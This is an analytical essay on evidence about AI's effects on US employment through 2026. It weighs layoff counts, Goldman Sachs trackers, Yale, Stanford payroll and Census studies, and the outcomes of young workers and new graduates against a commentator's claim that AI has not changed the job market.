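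Executives are more willing to talk about replacement in a confidential survey. When Baslandze and colleagues asked which roles AI would replace, 44% of the financial executives named at least some. But the same survey supports George in one respect. On a scale from 0 to 4, executives rated reducing labor costs at 2.0 as a reason for investing in AI, well below improving production efficiency at 2.9. In the Census survey, 66% of AI-using firms said they used AI only to augment tasks. Executives are therefore probably sincere when they emphasize augmentation, but a tool that augments the workers who stay can still eliminate other workers' jobs, as in Sun's example of the design firm.

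Public statements can also exaggerate AI's role in job losses. Blaming AI for layoffs may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales or overhiring, which Andreessen blamed for the recent cuts. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts in October 2025, its head of human resources cited AI as a reason to run a leaner company. Two days later, chief executive Andy Jassy told investors on an earnings call that the cuts were not really driven by AI, at least not yet, and attributed them to company culture. A simple count of AI mentions on the call would not have captured this contradiction.

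Research on this is still limited. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), Mark Ma reports that managers' optimism about AI has no measurable link to productivity, though some of their companies are cutting jobs. If AI has not yet made a company more productive, it is unlikely to be doing the work of the people who left. The company may instead be cutting jobs because of what it expects AI to do later, or using AI as an excuse, and outsiders can rarely tell which.

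Even taken at face value, the layoffs that companies attribute to AI have been a small part of the total. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 1.2 million announced job cuts in the United States in 2025, and employers cited AI for roughly 55,000 of them, or less than 5%. From January to October 2026, the firm counted 617,189 announced cuts in total, 44% fewer than in the same months of 2025. Federal government cuts exaggerate this decline because they added nearly 300,000 to the 2025 count, but the total would have fallen without them too. So there was no general wave of layoffs in 2026, whatever reasons employers gave. The count would not show a fall in hiring, since companies don't announce the vacancies they decide not to fill.

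## Employment across the whole workforce

National employment statistics avoid some of the problems of asking executives, but they don't record why employment changes, so researchers have to infer AI's effect by comparing groups of workers.

### Comparing exposed and less exposed workers

Researchers score occupations by their exposure to AI, then compare how employment or unemployment has changed in high- and low-scoring occupations since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) gives an occupation a higher score if AI could do its tasks, if people already use Claude for them at work, if much of that use is automated, and if the tasks make up a large part of the job.

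SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief from a Stanford economic policy institute, compares changes in unemployment among workers with different levels of exposure to AI. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth. If both rates would have risen equally without AI, its effect on the most exposed workers' rate is 0.77 − 0.85 = −0.08 points, which is close to zero.

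The two groups may already have been diverging before ChatGPT, however. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) found in unemployment insurance records that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. The Federal Reserve started raising interest rates sharply in March of that year, which may have hurt hiring in the same occupations. In a simple comparison of the years before and after ChatGPT, the effect of interest rates could therefore look like an effect of AI.

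The choice of exposure score also matters a little. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, tried several in *All Quiet on the AI Front*. It found that unemployment rose slightly faster among exposed workers on two of them. Exposed workers were no more likely than others to leave the labor force or change occupations. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026) used records of what people do with Claude to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. They found no detectable effect on employment but did find one on wages.

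### The Yale Budget Lab

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, also tracks the mix of occupations across the economy. For example, if clerks fell from 10% to 8% of all workers while nurses rose from 5% to 7%, the mix would change by two percentage points. Large-scale automation should make the mix change unusually fast and shrink the share of people in jobs exposed to AI.

The lab's researchers described their first results in *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, published by Brookings in October 2025. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix of jobs had changed slightly faster than it did when computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI had stayed steady, and unemployed people were not increasingly likely to come from exposed jobs.

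George quotes the lab's April 2026 release among his evidence of "no change". EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab reached a similar conclusion in its 14 October analysis, which found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment. This is some of the best evidence on George's side, but the researchers compared their method to a detector that would notice a house burning down but might miss a small fire on the stove.

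Studies of how people move into and out of work have found smaller effects. Kaymak's *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Cleveland Fed, November 2026) found that unemployment has risen more in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among young workers. People in those occupations are not losing their jobs any faster, but they take longer to find new ones. This conflicts with SIEPR's comparison, perhaps because the two use different exposure scores and periods. Ahn and Carollo's *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026) also found that job finding and job switching fell more among exposed workers.

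Writing for the Richmond Fed, Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) found in *Aggregate or Structural?* that job finding fell most among workers who were highly exposed to AI and had stable employment histories, but that this group is too small to explain the national decline. Less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since mid-2023. The economists conclude that AI exposure is an important factor but not the dominant one.

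### Goldman's estimates and George's captions

The caption on one of George's charts says that Goldman's estimated substitution effects "are more than balanced-out" by augmentation, but Goldman's published estimates show the opposite. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, reported on 6 April that substitution had eliminated about 25,000 jobs a month over the past year, while augmentation had added about 9,000, little more than a third of the loss. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), published 12 days before George's essay, calls the result "a modest net drag" and estimates that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

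To get these figures, Goldman economist Elsie Peng combined a score for how easily AI could displace workers in an occupation with an index of how well AI complements them. For example, customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, but designers do less structured work and often have to visit sites, so they score higher on the index. Peng then used regressions to estimate how employment varied with both measures. The 16,000 figure is therefore a statistical estimate rather than a count of jobs.

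Peng thought the true loss was probably smaller, because the estimates don't fully include data-center construction or the extra demand from higher productivity and incomes. Morgan Stanley separately attributed at most 0.1 points of unemployment to AI, according to Axios' *AI's impact on the job market is starting to show up* (2026). So George was right that the effect was small but wrong about its direction. Goldman's findings do fit another of his captions, which describes stronger hiring in "augmented" industries and weaker hiring in those at risk of substitution.

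George's "most succinct view of the scoreboard" is a caption that reports "still no statistically significant relationship" between AI and unemployment or employment growth. He doesn't name its source in the text, but it matches Goldman's earlier findings. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted the bank as still seeing no economy-wide relationship between AI exposure and labor market outcomes.

Goldman's findings changed over the following year. By August 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*, the bank thought AI was clearly slowing hiring, but only in a narrow set of industries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports that Goldman's December tracker found a statistically significant link between higher AI use in an industry and both weaker payroll growth, excluding manufacturing, and higher unemployment.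 Goldman sees losses in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, quotes Goldman's Sarah Dong, who wrote that AI's impact had become "increasingly visible in recent months".

Goldman's new result doesn't necessarily contradict Yale's, because Goldman compared industries by how much their firms use AI, while Yale compared occupations. Industry comparisons also have a weakness. Computing and publishing firms use AI most, and technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back later, which could be mistaken for an effect of AI. Still, George can no longer cite the lack of a significant relationship as settled.

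### Software developers and product managers

George's main example of augmentation, the growth in software jobs since the start of 2025, has held up fairly well. SIEPR, citing July 2026 data from the job site Indeed, reports that postings for software developers had grown faster than those for other occupations over the previous year. Employment in coding-heavy occupations was still growing, though more slowly than before.

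But the recovery began from a low point. George projected that developer postings would take up to two years to pass their pre-pandemic level. Goldman research reported by the Miami Herald found that computer and information workers were among the groups whose job openings had fallen most since 2019. Openings can recover and still be below their earlier level: if they fell from 100 to 60 and then rose to 75, they would be up 25% from the bottom and down 25% from where they started.

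George cites a newsletter's count showing more openings for product managers, who decide what software teams should build, than at any time since 2022. He calls this a recovery from a "rate-driven collapse", meaning one caused by high interest rates. If interest rates caused the collapse, the recovery may have little to do with AI. Companies also don't fill every job they advertise.

By December, unemployment among young technology workers had risen above the rate for all technology workers, according to Goldman's tracker. Demand for developers can grow while beginners find it harder to get hired, so George's postings data can't show whether AI is replacing some programmers.

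### Jobs from building data centers

George's claim that AI has been a net creator of jobs looks stronger than it did in May. Goldman estimates that construction jobs exposed to data centers have risen by 319,000 since 2022, relative to the broader trend in construction. The estimate was 212,000 when Fortune reported on Goldman's tracker in early June, so it has grown by 107,000 in six months, or about 18,000 a month. In June, Goldman put AI's net drag on the industries it affects at about 11,000 jobs a month. If both figures are right and the drag has not grown, construction has recently added more jobs than AI has removed elsewhere.

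The comparison is rough. Goldman measures data-center construction against other construction, so the figure can rise when builders of homes and offices cut back. Some of the electricians now wiring data centers would have had work elsewhere. Revisions to the data may also account for part of the increase since June.

The 319,000 can't fairly be compared with the 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. The layoff count leaves out unfilled positions, as Lichtenberg points out, and it is a poor measure of the current pace, because the monthly count had fallen to about 1,200 by October.

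Even so, George was right about where hiring is strongest. In November, specialty trade contractors working on nonresidential buildings added 8,800 jobs while total payrolls fell. Ariane Curtis of the research firm Capital Economics called employment related to data centers the one continuing bright spot.

These jobs depend on continued spending. American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, equal to 2.1% of the economy. George expects demand for skilled trades to last at least until the end of the decade. But a crew's work on a data center ends when the building is finished, while the computers inside may go on replacing office workers for years.

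### Low unemployment with little hiring

*What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (Carbonaro, 2026) reports that the unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026, and the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million. The deadline for Amodei's forecast of 10 to 20% unemployment is still more than three years away, but the rate has fallen since he made it. The political writer Richard Hanania, quoted in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026), said it was very hard to see any progress toward the forecast level.

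Other figures in the same jobs report were much weaker. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that payrolls fell by 6,000 in November and that the labor force, meaning everyone working or looking for work, had shrunk by 1 million over the year. Since the number of unemployed people fell by only 0.9 million, the number with jobs must have stayed flat or fallen slightly. The unemployment rate therefore fell because the labor force shrank, not because more people had jobs. Payrolls, which are measured in a separate survey of employers, grew only slowly over the year.

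Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that most people who want a job already have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a country stuck with little hiring and little firing.

The unemployment rate can stay low in such a country because it depends on the flows both into and out of unemployment. If a share *s* of employed workers become unemployed each month and a share *f* of unemployed people find work, the rate settles at *s* / (*s* + *f*). Cutting both shares by the same proportion leaves the rate unchanged.

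| Job market | Workers who become unemployed each month | Unemployed people who find work each month | Unemployment rate | Average time to find work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1% | 24% | 4% | 4.2 months |
| Slow | 0.75% | 18% | 4% | 5.6 months |

In the slow market, workers are less likely to lose their jobs, but job seekers take longer to find one. Recent American figures resemble this case. Employers laid off 1.6 million people in September, or 1% of their staff, and new claims for unemployment benefits averaged 195,000 a week in early November, the lowest in the history of the series. But employers hired only 5.4 million people, equal to 3.4% of their staff.

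Retirements and lower immigration also reduce the number of new jobs the country needs, because they slow the growth of the labor force or shrink it. At 4% unemployment, a labor force that grows by 100,000 people a month needs 96,000 more jobs a month to keep the rate steady. One that shrinks by a million people a year can lose about 80,000 jobs a month without the rate rising. Goldman Sachs attributed the slowdown in job growth that began in 2025 to lower immigration and uncertainty about tariffs, so weak payrolls are not by themselves a sign that AI is reducing employment.

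Low unemployment also doesn't rule out an effect on hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) covers a November report that found the country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. People who would have taken the missing jobs may be working in other occupations, in which case the unemployment rate would not show the loss. Aging and immigration don't easily explain why white-collar jobs have done so much worse than others, but the report's researchers acknowledge that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might.

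### How large an effect would be visible

Goldman's estimate of 16,000 jobs a month adds up to 192,000 over a year. That is 0.1% of a labor force of about 172 million, the smallest change that the published unemployment rate can show. The monthly number would not be visible in payroll figures. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that economists had expected a gain of 90,000 jobs, so their forecast was off by 96,000, six times Goldman's monthly estimate. Revisions on the same day removed 78,000 jobs from the figures for September and October.

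A much larger effect could also go unnoticed in the national unemployment rate if something else pushed the rate down. The rate fell by half a percentage point over the past year, equivalent to about 860,000 people, and nobody can tell from the total whether it would have fallen further without AI. However, no plausible change in the labor force would hide a rise to 10%, which would mean about 17 million unemployed people, 10 million more than in November.

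Comparing occupations can detect smaller effects, but surveys reach only a sample of workers. Suppose a survey questions 12,000 people in the most exposed fifth and 12,000 in the least exposed, once before ChatGPT and once after, and about 4% are unemployed each time. Chance could shift the estimated effect by about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. The survey therefore might not detect it if AI raised unemployment among the most exposed fifth by half a point, or about 170,000 people. Averaging many months of surveys reduces the margin of error, which is one reason to give more weight to repeated results such as Yale's than to any single month's.

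More data would not fix every problem with comparing unemployment between occupations. If displaced office workers compete for jobs in shops and restaurants, unemployment may rise in both exposed and unexposed occupations, and the difference between them will understate the damage. Statisticians also classify unemployed people by their last job, so those who have never worked are not assigned to any occupation. The Dallas Fed found that employment of young people in exposed occupations fell mainly because fewer of them moved straight into work from outside the labor force. Unemployment comparisons would miss most of that decline.

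### What a null result up to 2026 can rule out

The national data are strong evidence that AI had not caused mass unemployment by the end of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about lasting job loss later, partly because many firms had barely begun to use AI. In late 2026, only 25% of American workplaces used it in any business function. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) suggests that 2026 may be the first year in which workplace use was widespread enough for an effect to show up, at least among new graduates.

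In Korinek and Suh's model, good early figures can also be followed by a collapse. The timing of past automation is another reason for caution, because companies seem to put off replacing people until they need to cut costs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reports Goldman's Joseph Briggs's finding that the share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, stayed stable while the economy grew, dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards. Across 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

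Briggs estimates that AI could eventually displace up to 9% of workers, which he had earlier put at about 15 million people over a decade. Spread evenly, that would be 125,000 a month. Employers already lay off 1.6 million people in an ordinary month, so layoffs would rise by only about 8%, and many of the people affected would find other work. If the same number of layoffs came within a year or two, during a recession, it would be a crisis.

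Goldman expects hiring and firing both to stay low through 2027, and AI to displace more workers after that. A recession would be a harder test of George's argument than the past four years of growth, but it would also make it harder to tell jobs lost to AI from jobs lost to weak demand.

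## Employment of young workers and new graduates

George's one exception to "no change" concerns a group too small to have much effect on national employment totals. In November 2022, people aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of a payroll sample that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks. If a tenth of them had lost their jobs, total employment in the sample would have fallen by less than 1%.

George points to growth in entry-level roles where AI augments workers. He suggests that the losses elsewhere may come from a general slowdown in hiring, or from workers "aging in place", growing older in their jobs while few younger people join them. In a footnote, he adds that the affected workers "appear to be recovering". He says unemployment among young software engineers had returned to its trend, and graduates were finding jobs faster while people without degrees were finding them more slowly. Economists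 have published much new evidence since he wrote in May 2026.

### The Stanford payroll study

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. The study was first published in August 2025 and was revised a year later with data through June 2026. Its sample covers full-time workers at firms that appear in the records every month since January 2021, which comes to between 3.5 and 5 million people a month.

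Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three-fifths. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

Almost half of the difference between 89 and 110 comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so the figure does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs.

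Earlier versions of the study estimated the gap at 13%, using data through July 2025, and then 16%, using data through September. Those estimates came from regressions that compare occupations within the same firm, to remove effects common to the whole firm. If a software company cut all its young staff by a tenth, the regressions would exclude the cut, but the simpler measure would include it, mostly as a loss in exposed occupations, where most of the company's staff work. By the simpler measure, the gap grew by four percentage points, from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. Comparing the original 13% estimate with the latest figure would suggest an increase of six points.

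The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations. Young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations became less likely to leave their employers after 2022, by at least as much as those in the least exposed fifth, so layoffs and resignations don't explain the gap. The decline in hiring resembles the start of the process Amodei described, though on a much smaller scale than he forecast.

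The economists used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude in each occupation to separate substitution from augmentation. For each standard deviation (a typical difference between occupations) that use leaned further toward substitution, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower among 22- to 25-year-olds, about 4 points lower among 26- to 30-year-olds, and less than 1 point lower among people over 40.

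The evidence only partly supports George's claim about augmentation. In the raw figures, young people's employment grew quickly in the occupations where augmentation makes up the largest share of AI use, but growth did not rise steadily with that share. After the economists controlled for substitution and total use, augmentation had no clear link with young people's employment. It was linked to higher employment only among workers over 40.

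Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind people learn from textbooks, better than it replaces the tacit knowledge they gain through practice. Beginners have mostly codified knowledge. Youth employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on it, but many of those occupations employ mostly graduates, and the link is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for education.

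### Doubts about the payroll result

The economists describe their findings as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused the decline. In a summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), they write that no single study, including theirs, is definitive. They also report several results that weaken their case.

During the pandemic, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. This relative employment level has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. The first 13 points of the fall only reversed the pandemic gain, and had done so by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. The remaining 17 points took it well below its 2018 and 2019 level, so the fall is more than a return to normal.

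Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. The economists estimate a gap of about 18% for young workers between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed. Accounting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap to about 9%. Also accounting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to about 8%, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell overall, with only small differences between more and less exposed jobs, which suggests a general problem with graduate work. But that can't explain why, in occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, the most exposed jobs shrank while the least exposed grew.

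If AI replaces what people learn at college, 18% is the better estimate, because accounting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure. The 9% estimate, which accounts for education, is better if something else damaged the job market for graduates.

The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024, it was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 points, within the margin of error, in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey. Both sources show a gap of more than 20 points in professional, information and financial services. They disagree mostly about education, health care and public administration, where the national survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than unexposed ones. Part of the disagreement may come from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. Still, the 19% figure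 describes ADP's clients, which are larger than typical firms, so it is not an estimate for the whole country.

The kind of estimate behind the old headline has become less reliable. The first version of the study estimated a within-firm decline of about 11% for the most exposed fifth. With the improved and extended data, the same method gives a decline of about 5%, which could be due to chance. The estimate for the next most exposed fifth held up, at about 12%.

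### The Dallas Fed and Census studies

George doesn't name the other studies he has in mind. The Dallas Fed's is probably *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, by Atkinson and Yamco. They used the government's monthly household survey and found that the share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

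This decline is much milder than the one in the payroll data. Since this age group makes up about 9% of the labor force, the loss would add only about 0.1 percentage points to national unemployment even if everyone affected were jobless. Atkinson and Yamco also found no rise in layoffs, but the chance that a young person entering the labor force would find AI-exposed work within the first month had fallen by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. They saw no similar pattern in past business cycles.

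The Census study is probably Lee Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), which uses records that link employers to their workers. Tucker grouped jobs by industry and state instead of by occupation. In the fifth of these groups most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. As in the Stanford study, the main cause was a fall in hiring, and Tucker found the pattern in most sectors.

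Tucker also writes in the abstract that the rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025. This gives George's footnote less support than it seems to, because the rate is the number of people hired divided by the number employed, so it can recover even when fewer people get jobs. For example, firms that employ 100 young people and hire 20 each quarter have a rate of 20%. If their young staff shrinks to 88, they can return to roughly the same rate by hiring 18, although young employment hasn't returned to 100.

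### What happened to new graduates

Counts of young workers in an occupation leave out those who never got into it. In *Graduating Into Disruption*, Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026) avoid this problem by starting from what people studied. They scored each college major by the jobs its graduates entered before ChatGPT, then compared successive graduating classes. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Hill (2026) explains that the study matches graduation records to employment and earnings records, so it follows graduates into any industry, including restaurants.

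*Graduating into Disruption* reports that for the tenth of majors most exposed to AI, the share of graduates with a job soon after graduation fell by 5 percentage points and initial earnings fell by 13%, or $7,800 a year on a starting salary of $60,000. According to Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, economists would expect an earnings loss of about that size among people who graduate into a severe recession, but there was no recession. About half of the loss came from lower earnings within industries, and the other half came from a shift into lower-paying industries, mainly retail and restaurants.

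The gaps narrow as graduates gain experience. Those who entered the labor market after ChatGPT also changed jobs more often, which suggests that some took a poor first job and then moved to a better one. But the most exposed graduates had not fully caught up by the end of the study period. Hill also notes that their earnings had begun to weaken before ChatGPT, so AI can't account for all of the decline.

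Fairlie and Wu found no spike in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among people aged 22 to 25 who have a bachelor's degree but no higher degree and are no longer enrolled in school. The group's unemployment rate also did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate is nearly 2 percentage points higher in June, July and August than in the rest of the year because so many graduates begin looking for work at once, so Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers.

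They also counted "sidelined" graduates, who want a job but aren't actively looking for one. The official unemployment rate leaves this group out, so it could have missed a problem among discouraged graduates. Including them adds nearly 2 points to the graduates' rate, but the broader rate doesn't show a significant increase either.

### How the findings fit together

These studies appear to contradict each other partly because they measure different things.

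| Data | Young people covered | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP payrolls | Aged 22–25, in the two most exposed fifths of occupations | Employment relative to less exposed occupations, June 2026 | 19% lower |
| Employer records | Aged 22–24, in the most exposed fifth of industries | Employment, ten quarters after ChatGPT | 12% lower |
| Graduate records | Graduates of the most exposed tenth of majors | Employment and earnings soon after graduation | 5 points and 13% lower |
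| Household survey | Aged 20–24, in the most exposed third of occupations | Share working in them, September 2025 | Down from 16.4% to 15.5% |
| Household survey | All recent graduates aged 22–25 | Unemployment, summer 2026 | No significant rise |

A large job loss in exposed occupations can have little effect on total employment. In November 2022, the two most exposed fifths of occupations provided about 57% of young people's jobs in the ADP sample, or 570 of every 1,000, leaving 430 in the rest. An 11% fall removes 63 jobs from the first group, and 10% growth adds 43 to the second, so total young employment falls by only 20, or 2%. Not all of the 43 workers added would otherwise have had exposed jobs, but the total is the same either way.

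Job losses in the majors most exposed to AI also look smaller when averaged over all graduates. If those majors account for a tenth of graduates, a 5-point fall in their employment rate lowers the overall rate by half a point. A household survey that includes few recent graduates could easily miss that. It would also miss most of the fall in earnings, because a computer science graduate who works in a restaurant counts as employed.

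Fairlie and Wu's baseline could also hide part of any effect of AI. They compare 2026 with the previous four years, most of which came after ChatGPT, whereas Orr and colleagues use 2022 as their benchmark. Suppose AI had raised graduate unemployment by half a percentage point every year from 2023, reaching 2 points in 2026. The effect would have averaged 0.75 points over the summers of 2022 to 2025, so the comparison would show a rise of only 1.25 points. Fairlie and Wu's result is good evidence against a sudden jump in 2026, when workplace use of AI had become much more common, but weaker evidence against gradual damage that began earlier. Their comparison groups may also have suffered, if graduates who couldn't find office work competed with people without degrees for other jobs.

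The null result still matters, because a rise in graduate unemployment on the scale of Amodei's forecast would show up in any of these surveys. The evidence points to fewer good first jobs in particular fields, but so far not to widespread unemployment among young workers.

### Rival explanations

The interest rate increases of 2022 are the most obvious alternative explanation to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and the gap stayed at about 18%. Some of the most sensitive occupations are in construction, where exposure to AI is low. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software companies. Tucker estimates that monetary policy could explain up to a quarter of the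 relative decline in young people's employment through mid-2025, or about 3 of the 12 percentage points.

Overhiring during the pandemic is a plausible cause in technology, and Hill still considers it a partial one. But excluding computer occupations barely changes the Stanford result, and excluding technology firms shrinks it only slightly. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, Dodini and Smith found that by early 2025 Texas occupations had about 8% fewer postings, relative to other occupations, for each additional 10 percentage points of their tasks that AI could automate. Companies that had existed throughout the period cut back as much as the rest. Dodini and Smith compared occupations within the same industry, so a slump across the whole technology industry can't explain the result, though software firms' overhiring of programmers in particular might. They estimate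 that exposure to AI reduced total online job postings in Texas by a modest 2.6% in 2025. Beginners probably bear much of that reduction, because fewer than half of the typical firm's advertisements ask for more than two years' experience.

Remote work is a better-supported alternative explanation to AI. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release, and he suspects remote work. The New York Fed found that companies are less likely to hire recent graduates into jobs that people can do from home, perhaps because beginners are harder to train at a distance. It also found that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is available.

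The Stanford economists found that accounting for remote work reduced their gap only from 18% to about 15%, and that exposed occupations did worse even where working from home is impractical, as with bank tellers and receptionists. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, concluded instead that remote work accounts for much of AI's apparent effect. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied Lambert and Schindler's method to ADP's records, AI's link to junior hiring became stronger and remote work's became weaker. Because the same method produced opposite results in the two datasets, neither result is secure. The two causes may also work together, because firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt AI.

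George's explanations, a hiring slowdown and aging in place, are much the same. If an occupation has 100 workers aged 22 to 25 and 25 of them turn 26 each year, employers must hire 25 young people a year to keep the group at 100. If they hire only 20, the group shrinks by 5% in a year without layoffs. Shops can rely less on hiring people aged 22 to 25, since many of their workers in that group started at 18. A general hiring slowdown would therefore reduce the number of young workers more in office jobs than in shops, even without AI. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) supports part of this. It attributes the largest share of young workers' difficulties between April 2023 and December 2025 to a fall in overall job openings, but also a meaningful share to demand for AI-related jobs, particularly among new graduates.

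But the slowdown can't easily account for the whole Stanford result. Exposed jobs also did worse among 18- to 21-year-olds and in occupations that don't require a degree, where employers depend on new hires about equally whether or not the work is exposed. The rate at which people aged out of the group also changed little.

*Class of 2026*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that AI is probably not driving the rise in youth unemployment, because unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. That pattern does suggest a common cause, but AI could still have made matters worse for some graduates. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* shows that graduates' employment advantage over all workers was already shrinking before ChatGPT, falling by 0.6 percentage points between the summer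 of 2021 and ChatGPT's release. The decline sped up to a full point over the following year, but few companies were using AI for much then.

Timing is the weakest part of both the argument that AI has reduced employment among young workers and the argument that it hasn't. Tucker found a sudden drop in hiring right after ChatGPT's release, but few firms could have replaced junior staff with a chatbot within weeks. Some managers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that, with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. Yet the gap was still widening in 2026, when interest rates had come down and the pandemic boom was long over.

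The age pattern is the best evidence that AI has contributed to the decline. Interest rates and remote work don't obviously explain why employment fell among young people mainly where AI substitutes for workers, but not among older people in the same occupations. Most likely, other forces started the decline and AI has added to it since about 2024. SIEPR concludes more cautiously that the tough market for graduates "may be partly due to AI", and no study has established how large that part is.

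### Whether entry-level work was recovering

Later data support George's footnote more on graduate unemployment than on exposed jobs. The New York Fed's unemployment rate for recent graduates was 5.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that it had fallen to 5.2% by the November update, still above the national rate. Over the same period, the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't usually require a degree rose from 42% to 42.5%.

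In exposed occupations, the Stanford data show no recovery through June. The Digital Economy Lab's dashboard gives these annual changes in employment for early-career workers:

| | Average since November 2022 | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, least exposed fifth | +2.7% | +1.1% |

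Jobs exposed to AI disappeared slightly faster in the latest year than before, which contradicts George. But the least exposed jobs also did worse, especially for women, and AI is unlikely to be the reason. Some of the recent weakness therefore seems to come from a poor job market for young workers in general.

George's two pieces of evidence are weak. The unemployment rate for young software engineers leaves out graduates who have yet to get a first job in software, and Goldman's December figures for young technology workers contradict it. His job-finding figures don't show whether graduate hiring has really recovered or graduates are settling for jobs that don't need a degree. Settling can help graduates find work faster, and people without degrees would then have more trouble finding it. George considers that pattern the opposite of what AI would cause.

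His claim that these losses hardly affect total employment is better supported, but a bad start can affect the workers themselves for years. Gioino cites an analysis by the Strada Institute and the Burning Glass Institute, which found that a year after leaving college, 52% of graduates were in jobs that don't require a degree, and 45% still were a decade later. Most of those careers began long before ChatGPT, so AI did not create the problem, but it may be pushing more graduates into such jobs.

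Future figures will be harder to interpret because students have started to react. Undergraduate enrollment in computer science was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. When those smaller classes graduate, fewer people will compete for each junior programming job, and unemployment among new computer science graduates could fall even if companies never resume hiring at the old rate.

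## Wages, labor's share of income and who owns AI

The United States could have an underclass even at 4% unemployment if enough graduates ended up waiting tables while the owners of AI grew richer.

George replies that when the rich spent earlier fortunes on services, the extra demand "led to a massive ramp in median wages". He gives no figure or source for this. He mentions the 1990s, and median pay did rise faster than prices in the second half of that decade. It then grew much more slowly, gaining only about 7% after inflation between 2000 and 2019, while the founders of Google, Facebook and Amazon became some of the richest people in the world.

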